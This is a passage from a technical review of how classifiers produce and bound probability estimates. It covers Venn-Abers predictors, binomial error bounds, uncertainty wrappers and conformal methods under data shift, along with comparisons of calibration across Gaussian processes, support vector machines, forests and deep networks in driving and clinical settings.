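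The theorem doesn't guarantee that the interval between the two probabilities contains the true probability, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) claims that it does. Vovk and Petej give the example of a predictor that ignores the input and uses only the number of positives so far. If 352 of 1,000 earlier patients had sepsis, it outputs 0.3516 and 0.3526 for everyone. This predictor meets their definition of validity, even though one patient's actual risk may be 2% and another's 90%.

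Some systems need a single number, so the pair has to be merged. For 0.67 and 1, the formula in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* gives 0.75, and the one in *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives 0.72. Vovk and Petej recommend merging only for comparing methods, because the gap between the pair's two numbers carries information. A vehicle that may go only when the probability of a clear road exceeds 0.9 could use the lower one and stop.

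In their tests on nine data sets with six kinds of classifier, the method and a simplified version of it usually improved the classifier's probabilities. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) extended the approach from predicting two classes to predicting unbounded numbers, which required adding an element of conformal prediction.

The gap doesn't reliably reveal unfamiliar inputs, though. When the classifier is fixed, the pair depends only on the score, so it has the same weakness as Platt scaling far from the training data. An input far from that data will still get a narrow gap if many held-out examples have similar scores.

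### Exact bounds from counting errors

The most direct guarantee comes from testing a finished classifier on independent cases and counting its errors. Suppose it makes $k$ errors in $n$ cases. The upper bound on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of $\varepsilon$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ errors if the true rate is $\varepsilon$. This probability is smaller at any higher rate. If no errors are seen, the bound is about $3/n$, the rule already used for the stop-or-go decision.

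| Errors in 3,000 cases | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

Testers need about three million error-free cases to support an error rate of one in a million, and a single error raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. A better formula won't lower the requirement, because a classifier with an error rate of exactly one in a million would pass three million tests about 5% of the time.

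The bound holds only if the developers finalize the classifier before the test. Suppose they try ten versions on the same 3,000 cases and choose one that made no errors. If every version has a true error rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them makes no errors can be 40% or more. Testing all ten at a stricter confidence level of 99.5% restores the guarantee, but it takes about 5,300 cases.

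The cases also have to be independent. Thirty video frames of the same road sign are closer to one case than to thirty, since dirt on the lens or an odd viewing angle affects them all.

### Probabilistic safety regions

A designer can also use the binomial formula to decide where a system may act. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) starts from a classifier whose boundary moves with a single parameter. For a support vector machine, this parameter is a threshold on the decision function. If high scores mean "safe", raising the threshold shrinks the region that the system treats as safe.

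The method takes $n$ fresh labelled examples and looks at the scores of the unsafe ones. It sets the threshold at the $r$-th highest of these, so at most $r-1$ unsafe examples remain inside the region. The designer chooses $n$ and $r$ so that, if the true rate were $\varepsilon$, the probability of fewer than $r$ such events in $n$ cases would be at most $\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples,

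$$P(\text{case is unsafe and inside the region})\le\varepsilon$$

With $r=1$, this is the rule for zero errors, and 3,000 examples are enough for $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ at 95% confidence. A larger $r$ requires more examples but prevents a single unusual unsafe case from shrinking the region to almost nothing. For $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the paper's formula gives 10,320 examples and $r=52$. A designer who compares $m$ versions of the classifier must multiply $\delta$ by $m$.

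The theorem limits the share of all cases that are both unsafe and inside the region. Carlevaro and colleagues also describe it as a limit on the probability that a case inside the region is unsafe, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. If the region covers only 5% of all cases and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, up to a fifth of the cases inside could be unsafe. To get the stronger guarantee, a designer can collect new cases inside the finished region and apply the binomial bound to them.

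They tested the method on simulated platoons, lines of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control. The leading vehicle brakes, and the classifier predicts from speeds, distances, braking force and the quality of the radio link whether two vehicles will collide. Three types of classifier, each with nine settings, had 10,320 calibration examples for a limit of 0.01:

| Classifier | Measured rate of collisions inside the region | Safe calibration cases inside the region |
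|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.01 to 0.04 | 825 to 2,361 |
| Support vector data description (a sphere around the safe examples) | 0.01 to 0.02 | 2,395 to 3,548 |
| Logistic regression | 0.02 | 5,350 to 5,378 |

More than half of the 27 measured rates are above the limit. The size of the calibration set corresponds to $\delta=10^{-6}$, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Perhaps the calibration and test cases were not exchangeable, or the table reports collisions as a share of the cases inside the region. The paper doesn't discuss the excess, so the experiment can't count as confirmation of the theorem.

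### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper gives a separate error bound for each set of operating conditions, such as day and night. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the idea in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, using traffic sign recognition as their example.

The wrapper leaves the classifier unchanged and uses information about the circumstances, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree sorts these circumstances into leaves with similar error rates. The designers then run the classifier on separate data that represent the intended use, count the errors in each leaf and compute an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022, *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*). In operation, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current conditions and reports its bound. A second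 part of the wrapper checks whether the system is within its intended scope, for example by using GPS to check that the vehicle is in the country it was designed for.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) required at least 200 calibration cases per leaf and a confidence of 99.9%. At that confidence, a leaf with 200 cases and no errors has an upper bound of about 3.4% on its error rate, and a bound of 0.72% requires at least 960 cases. Splitting the data into more leaves describes the conditions better but provides fewer cases for each bound.

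Their system took a majority vote over its classifications of successive images of the same sign, which reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. The wrapper's tree also used information from the earlier images, such as how often their classifications agreed with the current vote. The wrapper assigned its lowest bound, 0.72%, to 65.9% of the test cases.

The study also tested multiplying the error chances of successive images, which treats their errors as independent. For three images with an 8% chance of error each, this gives 0.05%. The rule was highly overconfident in the tests because the same rain or dirt spoiled one image after another. The wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence, but its calibration images came from only 392 original series, each altered in 28 ways to simulate different conditions. If the bounds treat all these images as independent, the true confidence is below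 99.9%.

Gerber and colleagues point out that the reported uncertainty can jump at the boundary between two leaves, for example when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. They tried several smoother replacements for the tree. Random forests looked most promising, but all of the replacements were slower and harder to interpret. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied the wrapper to flow cytometry, a laboratory method for analysing cells.

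Within a leaf, the bound again applies to the average error rate, so an unknown type of sign on a clear day gets the same low uncertainty as a familiar one unless the designers included a condition that distinguishes them.

### Looking for gaps in the training data

Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, tried to identify such inputs from the training data. They started with a support vector machine that steers a robot along a wall. It was almost 100% accurate on its training examples but only 66% accurate on test examples from other parts of the input space, and its confidence on those test examples remained very high.

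Their method grows a decision tree that separates the training examples from imaginary points spread evenly through the space. This cuts the space into boxes with many or few training examples. A box with $n$ examples gets the score

$$S=\sum_j f_j\,\frac{n}{n+E\,\Delta_j}$$

where $f_j$ is the importance of feature $j$, $\Delta_j$ is the share of that feature's range that the box covers, and $E$ is the size of the training set divided by the number of features. With 1,000 examples and two equally important features, a box that covers half of each range scores 0.62 if it contains 400 examples and 0.04 if it contains 10. The system accepts an answer only if both this score and the classifier's own probability are high enough.

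In a test on breast cancer diagnosis, Gu and Easwaran considered cases to which the support vector machine gave a probability of at least 0.80. It was right on 99.5% of those with a box score of at least 0.20 and on 96.6% of the rest. The corresponding figures for a neural network were 91.6% and 82.1%. The difference was smaller on the robot data. It disappeared for the support vector machine on the cancer data when the threshold was 0.60, with 98.5% and 98.9% right. The test cases were a random sample of the same data sets, so these experiments didn't reproduce the shift that motivated the method.

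The box score has no guaranteed error rate. Gu and Easwaran suggest that conformal prediction within each box might supply one. They restrict the method to tables with few features, and it needs reliable estimates of each feature's importance. The boxes cover only the range between the smallest and largest training values, so the system needs a separate check for readings outside that range.

### When the data change

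The main objection to all these guarantees is that a deployed system rarely meets the same mix of cases as its test set. In the day-and-night example, if night images rise from 10% to 50% of images, the share of prediction sets that contain the true class falls from 90% to 58%, a drop that could not have been predicted from the old data.

New kinds of cases, like the unfamiliar objects discussed earlier, weaken guarantees of small error rates even more. Three million error-free tests support an error rate of one in a million only if such cases are rarer than one in a million.

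The simplest response is to collect new labelled data. Carlevaro and colleagues stress that the calibration examples need to match the conditions of use, not the training set. A team can keep an old classifier and recalibrate it for a new city if it can get enough labelled cases there.

If labels from the new conditions are not available, the team can reweight the old ones, using a method for conformal prediction that Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019. Each held-out score is weighted by the ratio of its input's frequency in the new conditions to its frequency in the old ones, and the cut is a quantile of the weighted scores. In the example, each night score would count 5 times and each day score 0.56 times. This restores the 90% average if the weights are right and an input's chance of belonging to each class hasn't changed. Weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 examples weighted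 this way are as informative as about 360 ordinary ones. The method can't help with a new kind of object, because there is no old example to reweight.

Online methods make no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021) adjust the working error rate after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true class and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and $\gamma=0.01$, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. Over 10,000 cases, the share of misses is certain to be within about one percentage point of 10%, whatever the sequence of cases. But the method needs the true class soon after each prediction. Hospitals can often confirm within a day whether a patient had sepsis. If a vehicle detects an obstacle only when they collide, the label comes too late.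 The guarantee also allows a run of misses after a sudden change, as long as later misses are rare enough to offset it.

Adversarially robust methods protect against small changes to each input. The program computes the highest score each class could get at any input within a stated distance of the one it received, and includes the class if that score passes the cut. Suppose the cut admits classes with a probability of at least 0.15 and "pedestrian" gets 0.10. If its probability reaches 0.22 somewhere within that distance, the program adds it to the set. The unaltered input is also within that distance, so the 90% guarantee still holds under attack. The verifiers for support vector machines, Gaussian processes and tree ensembles compute this kind of bound, so in principle they could supply it.

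For neural networks, early robust methods estimated the bound from around 10,000 random variations of each input. In 2025, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this number to about 150 on a standard image set. In the same year, Massena and colleagues avoided the sampling by using networks with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change. Both guarantees hold only up to the chosen distance, and a road sign of an unknown type is usually well beyond it.

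## Which of these classifiers are unsure when they are wrong?

On road images, Gaussian process classifiers and random forests usually assign lower confidence to their mistakes than support vector machines and boosted trees do. The difference is largest for objects missing from the training set. However, it has not led to consistently better stop-or-go decisions, and random forests also assign low confidence to their correct answers.

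### Confidence that follows correctness

Grimmett and colleagues call a classifier introspective if it is confident when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. Of two classifiers with the same error rate, the introspective one is safer, because the system can stop, take another picture or ask a person whenever the classifier is unsure.

They measure uncertainty by normalised entropy. For $c$ classes with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_c$, it is

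$$H_N=-\sum_{i=1}^{c}p_i\log_c p_i$$

Taking the logarithm to base $c$ keeps the result between 0 and 1 for any number of classes. With two classes, the result equals the entropy in bits, the measure of doubt used for tree ensembles. It is about 0.47 when one class has a probability of 0.9 and about 0.08 when one has a probability of 0.99.

They hypothesize that a classifier needs to average over many possible boundaries to be introspective. Support vector machines use one boundary, as does LogitBoost, a boosting method that turns the summed output of its trees into a probability with a sigmoid. A Gaussian process averages over every plausible function, weighting each by how well it explains the training data. The informative vector machine, a sparse Gaussian process that kept 40% of the training examples here, does the same. A random forest is intermediate because it averages 500 trees but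 weights them equally.

### Road signs of an unknown kind

The researchers trained seven classifiers to distinguish stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, using 200 images of each. All seven confidently and correctly classified another 200 images of each sign. The researchers then tested them on images of five other kinds of sign. Every answer was wrong, because the classifiers could choose only between the two signs they were trained on.

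The researchers repeated this 40 times with new samples of images and features. For one of the new signs, mean normalised entropy was 0.776 for the informative vector machine, 0.756 for the random forest, 0.476 for the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and 0.019 for LogitBoost. A classifier that always gave its chosen class a probability of 0.77, 0.78, 0.90 or 0.998, respectively, would have the same entropies. The results for all five signs were:

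| Classifier | Lowest mean entropy for any sign | Average of the five signs | Highest mean entropy for any sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative vector machine | 0.539 | 0.724 | 0.931 |
| Gaussian process, Gaussian kernel | 0.546 | 0.717 | 0.934 |
| Gaussian process, linear kernel | 0.569 | 0.726 | 0.925 |
| Random forest | 0.394 | 0.692 | 0.904 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 0.407 | 0.510 | 0.641 |
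| Support vector machine, linear kernel | 0.177 | 0.471 | 0.705 |
| LogitBoost | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.059 |

The ranking supports the hypothesis, but even the best classifiers were not very uncertain. A system that abstains when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8 hands a case over only if the entropy is above 0.72. With the informative vector machine, such a system would probably have accepted most images of two of the five signs.

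Individual classifiers also varied a lot. The paper lists "standard errors" of up to 0.239, but over 40 runs that would imply a standard deviation of about 1.5, which is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1. The figures are presumably standard deviations between runs. If so, the differences in the table are too large to be due to chance, but one trained linear support vector machine can be far more confident than another.

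In the histograms for a single run, the classifiers were most confident about the 70 km/h sign. Grimmett and colleagues put this down to its resemblance to the lorry sign. This illustrates their warning that a new kind of object can lie close to the training data.

An earlier version of the experiment, in *Knowing When We Don't Know* (Grimmett, Paul and colleagues, 2013), gave a less clear ranking. It tested five classifiers over ten runs, and they separated the two known signs nearly, but not quite, perfectly. The Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel was the most uncertain on average, but for one sign its entropy was 0.259, against 0.255 for the corresponding support vector machine. The Gaussian process with a linear kernel was more confident than that support vector machine on three of the five signs, so the choice of kernel can matter as much as averaging.

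The support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel gave nearly all images of a new sign the same entropy. For one sign, the mean entropy was 0.313 and the standard deviation within a run was only 0.012, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.94 every time. We would expect this if the kernel values were almost zero, leaving only the bias.

### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

A detector has to separate one kind of object from everything else, so the unfamiliar inputs are mostly unusual backgrounds and unusual views of the object. The training sets contained 250 traffic lights, 250 pedestrians or 200 cars, with 500 background patches each. The test sets were larger, with 8,000 pedestrians and 16,000 background patches in the largest. Recall, the share of real objects that a classifier detects, was similar for most of the classifiers when the threshold was 0.5:

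| Classifier | Traffic lights | Pedestrians | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative vector machine | 91.6% | 87.2% | 72.5% |
| Gaussian process, Gaussian kernel | 91.2% | 87.4% | 73.5% |
| Gaussian process, linear kernel | 89.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 92.0% | 86.9% | 74.9% |
| Support vector machine, linear kernel | 91.0% | 87.6% | 70.9% |
| LogitBoost | 90.8% | 79.4% | 68.1% |
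| Random forest | 89.7% | 59.8% | 55.1% |

The forest missed about 3,200 of the 8,000 pedestrians, three times as many as the informative vector machine. It also raised few false alarms, so with a lower threshold it would have found more pedestrians and still raised an acceptable number of false alarms.

The support vector machines and LogitBoost were generally confident whether they were right or wrong. The Gaussian process classifiers made most of their mistakes at high entropy, but they also gave fewer confident correct answers, which would mean more requests for help. The forest's probabilities were rarely far from 0.5, even when it was right. Its errors look good on a measure of introspection because it was unsure of nearly all its answers.

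### What the mistakes cost

Grimmett and colleagues then used each classifier to decide whether a vehicle should stop or go. The penalty for a needless stop was 1, and the penalty for a miss rose in steps from 1 to ten million.

The first figure in the 2016 paper shows 44 "catastrophic decisions" for the linear support vector machine, 17 for the one with a Gaussian kernel, 10 for LogitBoost, and none for the Gaussian process classifiers or the random forest. No definition of the term appears beside the figure. These numbers should no longer be quoted as findings, because in a correction appended to the paper the researchers report a fault in how they calibrated the support vector machines and list this figure among those affected.

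Limits on the fitting procedure kept the support vector machines from outputting any probability between about 0.000001 and 0.0025. Some values that belonged in this gap came out below 0.000001. Suppose missing an obstacle is 10,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, so the vehicle may go only if the probability of an obstacle is below about 0.0001. If the correct probability is 0.001, the vehicle should stop, but the faulty calibration could output less than 0.000001, and the vehicle would drive on.

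With the fault removed, the support vector machines made better decisions, especially the one with a Gaussian kernel. On traffic lights, the linear one still made worse decisions than every other classifier except LogitBoost, and both still made bad decisions on pedestrians. In additional runs on cars, the Gaussian process with a linear kernel made catastrophic decisions. The researchers withdrew their claim that introspective classifiers make better decisions in this experiment. They still consider the Gaussian process classifiers slightly more introspective, but found that this did not tangibly affect the decisions.

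They also simulated two classifiers, both wrong a quarter of the time. One was equally likely to be wrong at any stated probability, while the other made all its errors at probabilities near 0.5. The second never incurred a larger penalty than the first, however heavily misses were penalized. So introspection helps if a classifier has enough of it, but none of the real classifiers came close to the second simulated one. The forest avoided heavily penalized errors only by being unsure about every decision.

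The highest penalties also reward excessive caution. The traffic-light test has 1,000 lights and 2,500 background patches, and a program that always stops would receive a total penalty of 2,500. If the penalty for a confident miss is ten million, a classifier that confidently misses one light receives 4,000 times that total, however useful its other answers are.

### Why the ranking may not carry over

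Grimmett and colleagues kept the training sets small so that rare errors would appear in a test of manageable size. Larger sets would make unfamiliar inputs rarer, but they could also increase the classifiers' confidence in their remaining errors. The researchers noticed that the informative vector machine's confidence rose for both right and wrong answers when it kept more examples.

The classifiers also received engineered features, such as how well each of 200 small templates matched the image. Averaging over decision boundaries can't recover a difference that the features leave out.

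Software is another possible cause. The informative vector machine often did better than the full Gaussian process it approximates, and Grimmett and colleagues suspect that its library was better at fitting the kernel. If a difference between libraries can reverse the expected order within one family, it can also explain some of the differences between families.

LogitBoost was at a disadvantage because it used a fixed sigmoid, with $A=-2$ and $B=0$, whereas the support vector machines used one fitted to held-out scores. A fitted sigmoid might have helped LogitBoost on pedestrians and cars, where it made many errors, but would probably have done little for the unknown road signs. LogitBoost made no errors on the held-out stop and lorry signs, and with 200 of each, Platt's target probabilities are 0.995 and 0.005, so a fitted sigmoid would still map typical scores to probabilities near 0 or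 1.

*Driven Learning for Driving*, by Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues from the same group, put the uncertainty estimates to practical use. A classifier searched street images for traffic lights, a person labelled the images it was least sure about, and the classifier was trained again with the new labels. The informative vector machine selected more useful images for labelling than a calibrated support vector machine did, and it learned faster. This is further evidence that its uncertainty better matched its mistakes, although it comes from the same Paris images as the traffic-light test.

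Blair, Thompson and Robertson had less success with sonar in *Identifying Anomalous Objects in SAS Imagery Using Uncertainty* (2015). They trained detectors for cones and wedges on the seabed, then looked for cylinders, which the detectors had never seen, by flagging places where entropy was above 0.9. Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel flagged 12 of 27 cylinders and 17 other places. With a linear kernel, they flagged 24 cylinders but raised 2,804 false alarms in 61 images.

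Blair and colleagues found that all their detectors for the known shapes were significantly overconfident, including a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. A Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel could not learn to tell the shapes apart. They also cite their earlier study of pedestrian detection, in which recalibrated support vector machines were as reliable as Gaussian processes and much faster.

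### What recalibration repairs

That result agrees with a much broader comparison of calibration on ordinary test data. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2005) compared seven learning methods on seven problems, with 2,000 models for each. The methods included support vector machines, neural networks, single decision trees, boosted trees and bagged trees. Bagging averages trees trained on random samples of the data, much as a random forest does.

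Neural networks and bagged trees gave the best-calibrated probabilities without correction, while support vector machines and boosted trees were poorly calibrated. Grimmett and colleagues report that the two researchers found Platt scaling or isotonic regression effective at correcting the poorly calibrated methods. Forests did well without correction, although they tended to be underconfident. An example in scikit-learn's guide shows the same tendency, with many probabilities around 0.2 and 0.9 and very few close to 0 or 1.

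Support vector machines are rated differently in the two studies because the tests were different. The calibration study corrected and tested the classifiers on the same kind of data, so errors on held-out data could reveal overconfidence. In the road-sign study, the held-out data contained only the two known signs, so they could not show how confident a classifier would be about other signs. An engineer who expects only familiar inputs can choose the most accurate model and recalibrate it, but the model's behaviour before recalibration matters more if unfamiliar inputs are likely.

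### When the patients change

Models can also make errors on familiar inputs if the outcomes for those inputs change. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models, including logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network, to predict a hospital patient's risk of sudden kidney failure. They built the models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them, unchanged, on each of the next nine years.

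All of them kept ranking patients about equally well. According to the summary in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a patient who developed the injury had a higher predicted risk than one who did not in roughly 75% of pairs. But every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

If the fall reduced every patient's odds by the same factor, a patient with a 20% risk according to a 2003 model would have a true risk of about 16.5% by the end. A hospital that treats patients with a risk of 20% or more would treat this patient, even though the true risk is below its threshold. The model's output would not reveal the error, because an unchanged model gives the same probability for the same measurements in any year.

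The drift can be much larger. The same paper describes a score that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, tested on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%.

In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) found that random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions, both for kidney injury and for deaths within 30 days of admission. For deaths, though, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the forest. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) describe the mortality models, which they built on admissions from 2006, in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*. Davis recommends checking regressions more often, and Davis and colleagues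 advise updating models when they start to drift quickly rather than only every year or two.

Other medical data suggest the opposite. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, compares calibration slopes, which measure how fast the actual log-odds rise with the predicted log-odds. Predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too cautious if it is above 1. In Iwagami and colleagues' study of hospital readmissions, logistic regression kept a slope of about 1 on later patients, while forests and boosted trees had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93.

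The review also cites a forest with a slope of 1.412, which was underconfident like the one in the pedestrian test. If there were no other error, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to an actual risk of about 96%. The review attributes this slope to overfitting, but overfitting normally makes predictions too extreme, which would lower the slope.

A model's calibration can drift without making treatment decisions worse, because a wrong probability affects a decision only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of the treatment threshold. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis after Platt scaling. Calibration shifted for some uses of the delirium and sepsis models, but an analysis of the resulting treatment decisions found no loss of clinical usefulness.

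Moving a model to another hospital raises the same problem all at once. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review, describes a random forest with 20 variables that worked moderately well in five Chinese hospitals and better after local refitting. The review concludes that simple models and local recalibration matter more than a complex architecture when a model changes hospitals. It also cites an earlier review that found studies of kidney-injury models seldom reported calibration.

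## How do their uncertainty estimates compare with those of deep networks?

After recalibration, deep networks and the older classifiers can be about equally well calibrated on inputs that resemble the training data. Far from the training data, a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel returns to a probability of one half, while the most common kind of network gives more confident predictions. On images, however, a network usually makes far fewer mistakes and can detect differences that a kernel on pixels misses.

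### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare the classifiers themselves, testers have to give them the same training data and the same features. If a network receives camera images, a support vector machine receives 50 edge measurements computed from them, and the network is better calibrated, the reason may be the measurements rather than the classifier. Grimmett and colleagues gave their seven classifiers the same data and features, but none of the seven was a neural network. Using the same features also removes a network's main advantage, which is finding its own features in raw data. Someone choosing between complete systems therefore needs a second test, in which each classifier gets the inputs that suit it.

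Both models should be recalibrated in the same way before they are compared. Comparing a support vector machine after Platt scaling with a network that has not been recalibrated mostly measures the effect of Platt scaling. The result also depends on the computing budget. *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark for tabular data, reports that networks have caught up with boosted trees when they get more computing time and testers combine several tuned versions.

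The choice of measure can also change the result. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) showed that changing the number of bins in the expected calibration error can reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration. Bins with few predictions inflate the error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, the number it gets right typically differs from 80 by about three, so the bin shows an error of about 0.03 when the true error is zero. Log loss, which is minus the average natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, needs no bins. But like the Brier score, it depends on how well the classifier separates the cases as well as on its calibration.

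### How a network computes its confidence

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

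An ordinary softmax has $T=1$, so logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Temperature scaling chooses a better $T$ on held-out data. If it chooses $T=2$, the same logits give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. For two classes, this is Platt scaling with $B$ fixed at zero.

Other methods average over several networks. An ensemble trains a few networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities, much as a forest averages its trees. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that recalibrating each network before averaging can change the ensemble's output. Dropout switches off random units in a network during training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training and averaging over many runs, which requires only one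 trained network. A Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights and averages the predictions over it, as Laplace's method does with the latent values of a Gaussian process.

### Familiar data: from overconfidence to underconfidence

In the 2005 comparison by Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, neural networks were among the best calibrated classifiers without any correction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this no longer held. Most of the networks they tested had an expected calibration error between 4% and 10%, and the networks were typically overconfident. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had an error of 16.5%.

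Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, and when they used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. According to them, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence. For instance, raising the predicted probability of the true class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts an example's log loss from 0.105 to 0.010. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse.

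Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, which mixes all the logits through a full matrix, raised it to 25.5% because its thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out data. The researchers concluded that most of the miscalibration was simple overconfidence, which can be corrected with a single parameter.

Later networks did not follow the trend. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. These included vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference, so the researchers suspect that architecture matters more. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reported that vision transformers tended to be underconfident.

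Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the same tendency in newer networks. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ConvNeXt network was 86.2% accurate but had a calibration error of 0.094. If it was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 77%. An older vision transformer was only 81.8% accurate but had a calibration error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer, which removed most of the difference between them.

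Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable in medicine and other safety-critical work. But underconfidence is still harmful in an emergency brake that acts only when the probability reaches 90%. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, were better calibrated than transformers of any generation. Engineers today have to measure a deep network's calibration to know whether it is overconfident or underconfident, although in 2017 it was fair to describe deep networks as overconfident.

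Recalibration seems to help image networks more consistently than the older classifiers. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in almost 2,000 experiments, judging each method by whether it reduced the Brier score. This is a sound test because recalibration cannot make a model better at separating cases, so any reduction must come from better calibration. On two-class tabular datasets, where most of the models were trees or logistic regressions, about half of the methods did worse than no correction, compared with fewer than a fifth on images.

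In the same benchmark, Platt scaling ranked among the best two-class methods when applied to log-odds, but it made the probabilities of tabular models worse when applied directly to those probabilities. Scikit-learn applies it to probabilities when a model has no decision function. Engineers who recalibrate a forest or a boosted model with a sigmoid should therefore convert its probabilities to log-odds first.

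### Tabular data, where both kinds compete

Trees and networks perform about equally well when the data come as a table, such as one row per patient with columns for age and laboratory values. A newer kind of network, which includes TabPFN and TabICL, has been available for such data since about 2022. These networks are trained in advance on a huge number of artificial data sets. To classify a new patient, the model takes the whole training table and the new row as input and outputs class probabilities, with no further training. TabPFN's artificial data sets come from a prior, so its output approximates an average over many plausible functions, like that of a Gaussian process.

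*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) compares 21 classifiers on 30 two-class data sets, each split five times into training and test data. It measures calibration with Spiegelhalter's $Z$, which compares the Brier score with its expected value if the probabilities were correct. The table gives mean ranks, where 1 is the best possible and 21 the worst.

| Classifier | Kind | Rank for separating the classes | Rank for calibration |
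|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Pretrained network | 2.77 | 8.50 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 4.36 | 7.93 |
| TabPFN (version 2) | Pretrained network | 5.19 | 8.57 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 6.93 | 13.23 |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 9.05 | 10.29 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 9.07 | 16.65 |
| TabM | Network | 10.44 | 17.07 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Plain network | 16.18 | 16.03 |
| Support vector machine | Kernel machine | 16.67 | 3.93 |
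| Class frequencies only | No use of the input | 20.53 | 2.07 |

The support vector machine ranks second for calibration, behind a program that ignores its input, but this is weak evidence in its favour. It separated the classes poorly, and the calibration comparison was probably unequal. The table treats all outputs as uncorrected, but the support vector machine's scores must have been converted into probabilities, most likely by Platt scaling.

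The differences among boosted trees are as large as those between trees and networks. Spiegelhalter's test detected significant miscalibration in 40% of CatBoost's 150 test runs, 81% of LightGBM's and 97% of XGBoost's. Manokhin acknowledges that the test can miss errors that offset one another, for example when a model is overconfident at extreme probabilities and underconfident near one half.

Log loss reflects both calibration and the ability to separate the classes. In the underlying study, *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, TabICL had the best mean rank on log loss, at 2.52, followed by CatBoost at about 3.8. The plain network tended to do worse than the program that always outputs the class frequencies. Neural networks therefore produced both the best and some of the worst probabilities on tables. However, TabICL and TabPFN almost always needed the most processor time per prediction,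 which could rule them out for a vehicle's small processor.

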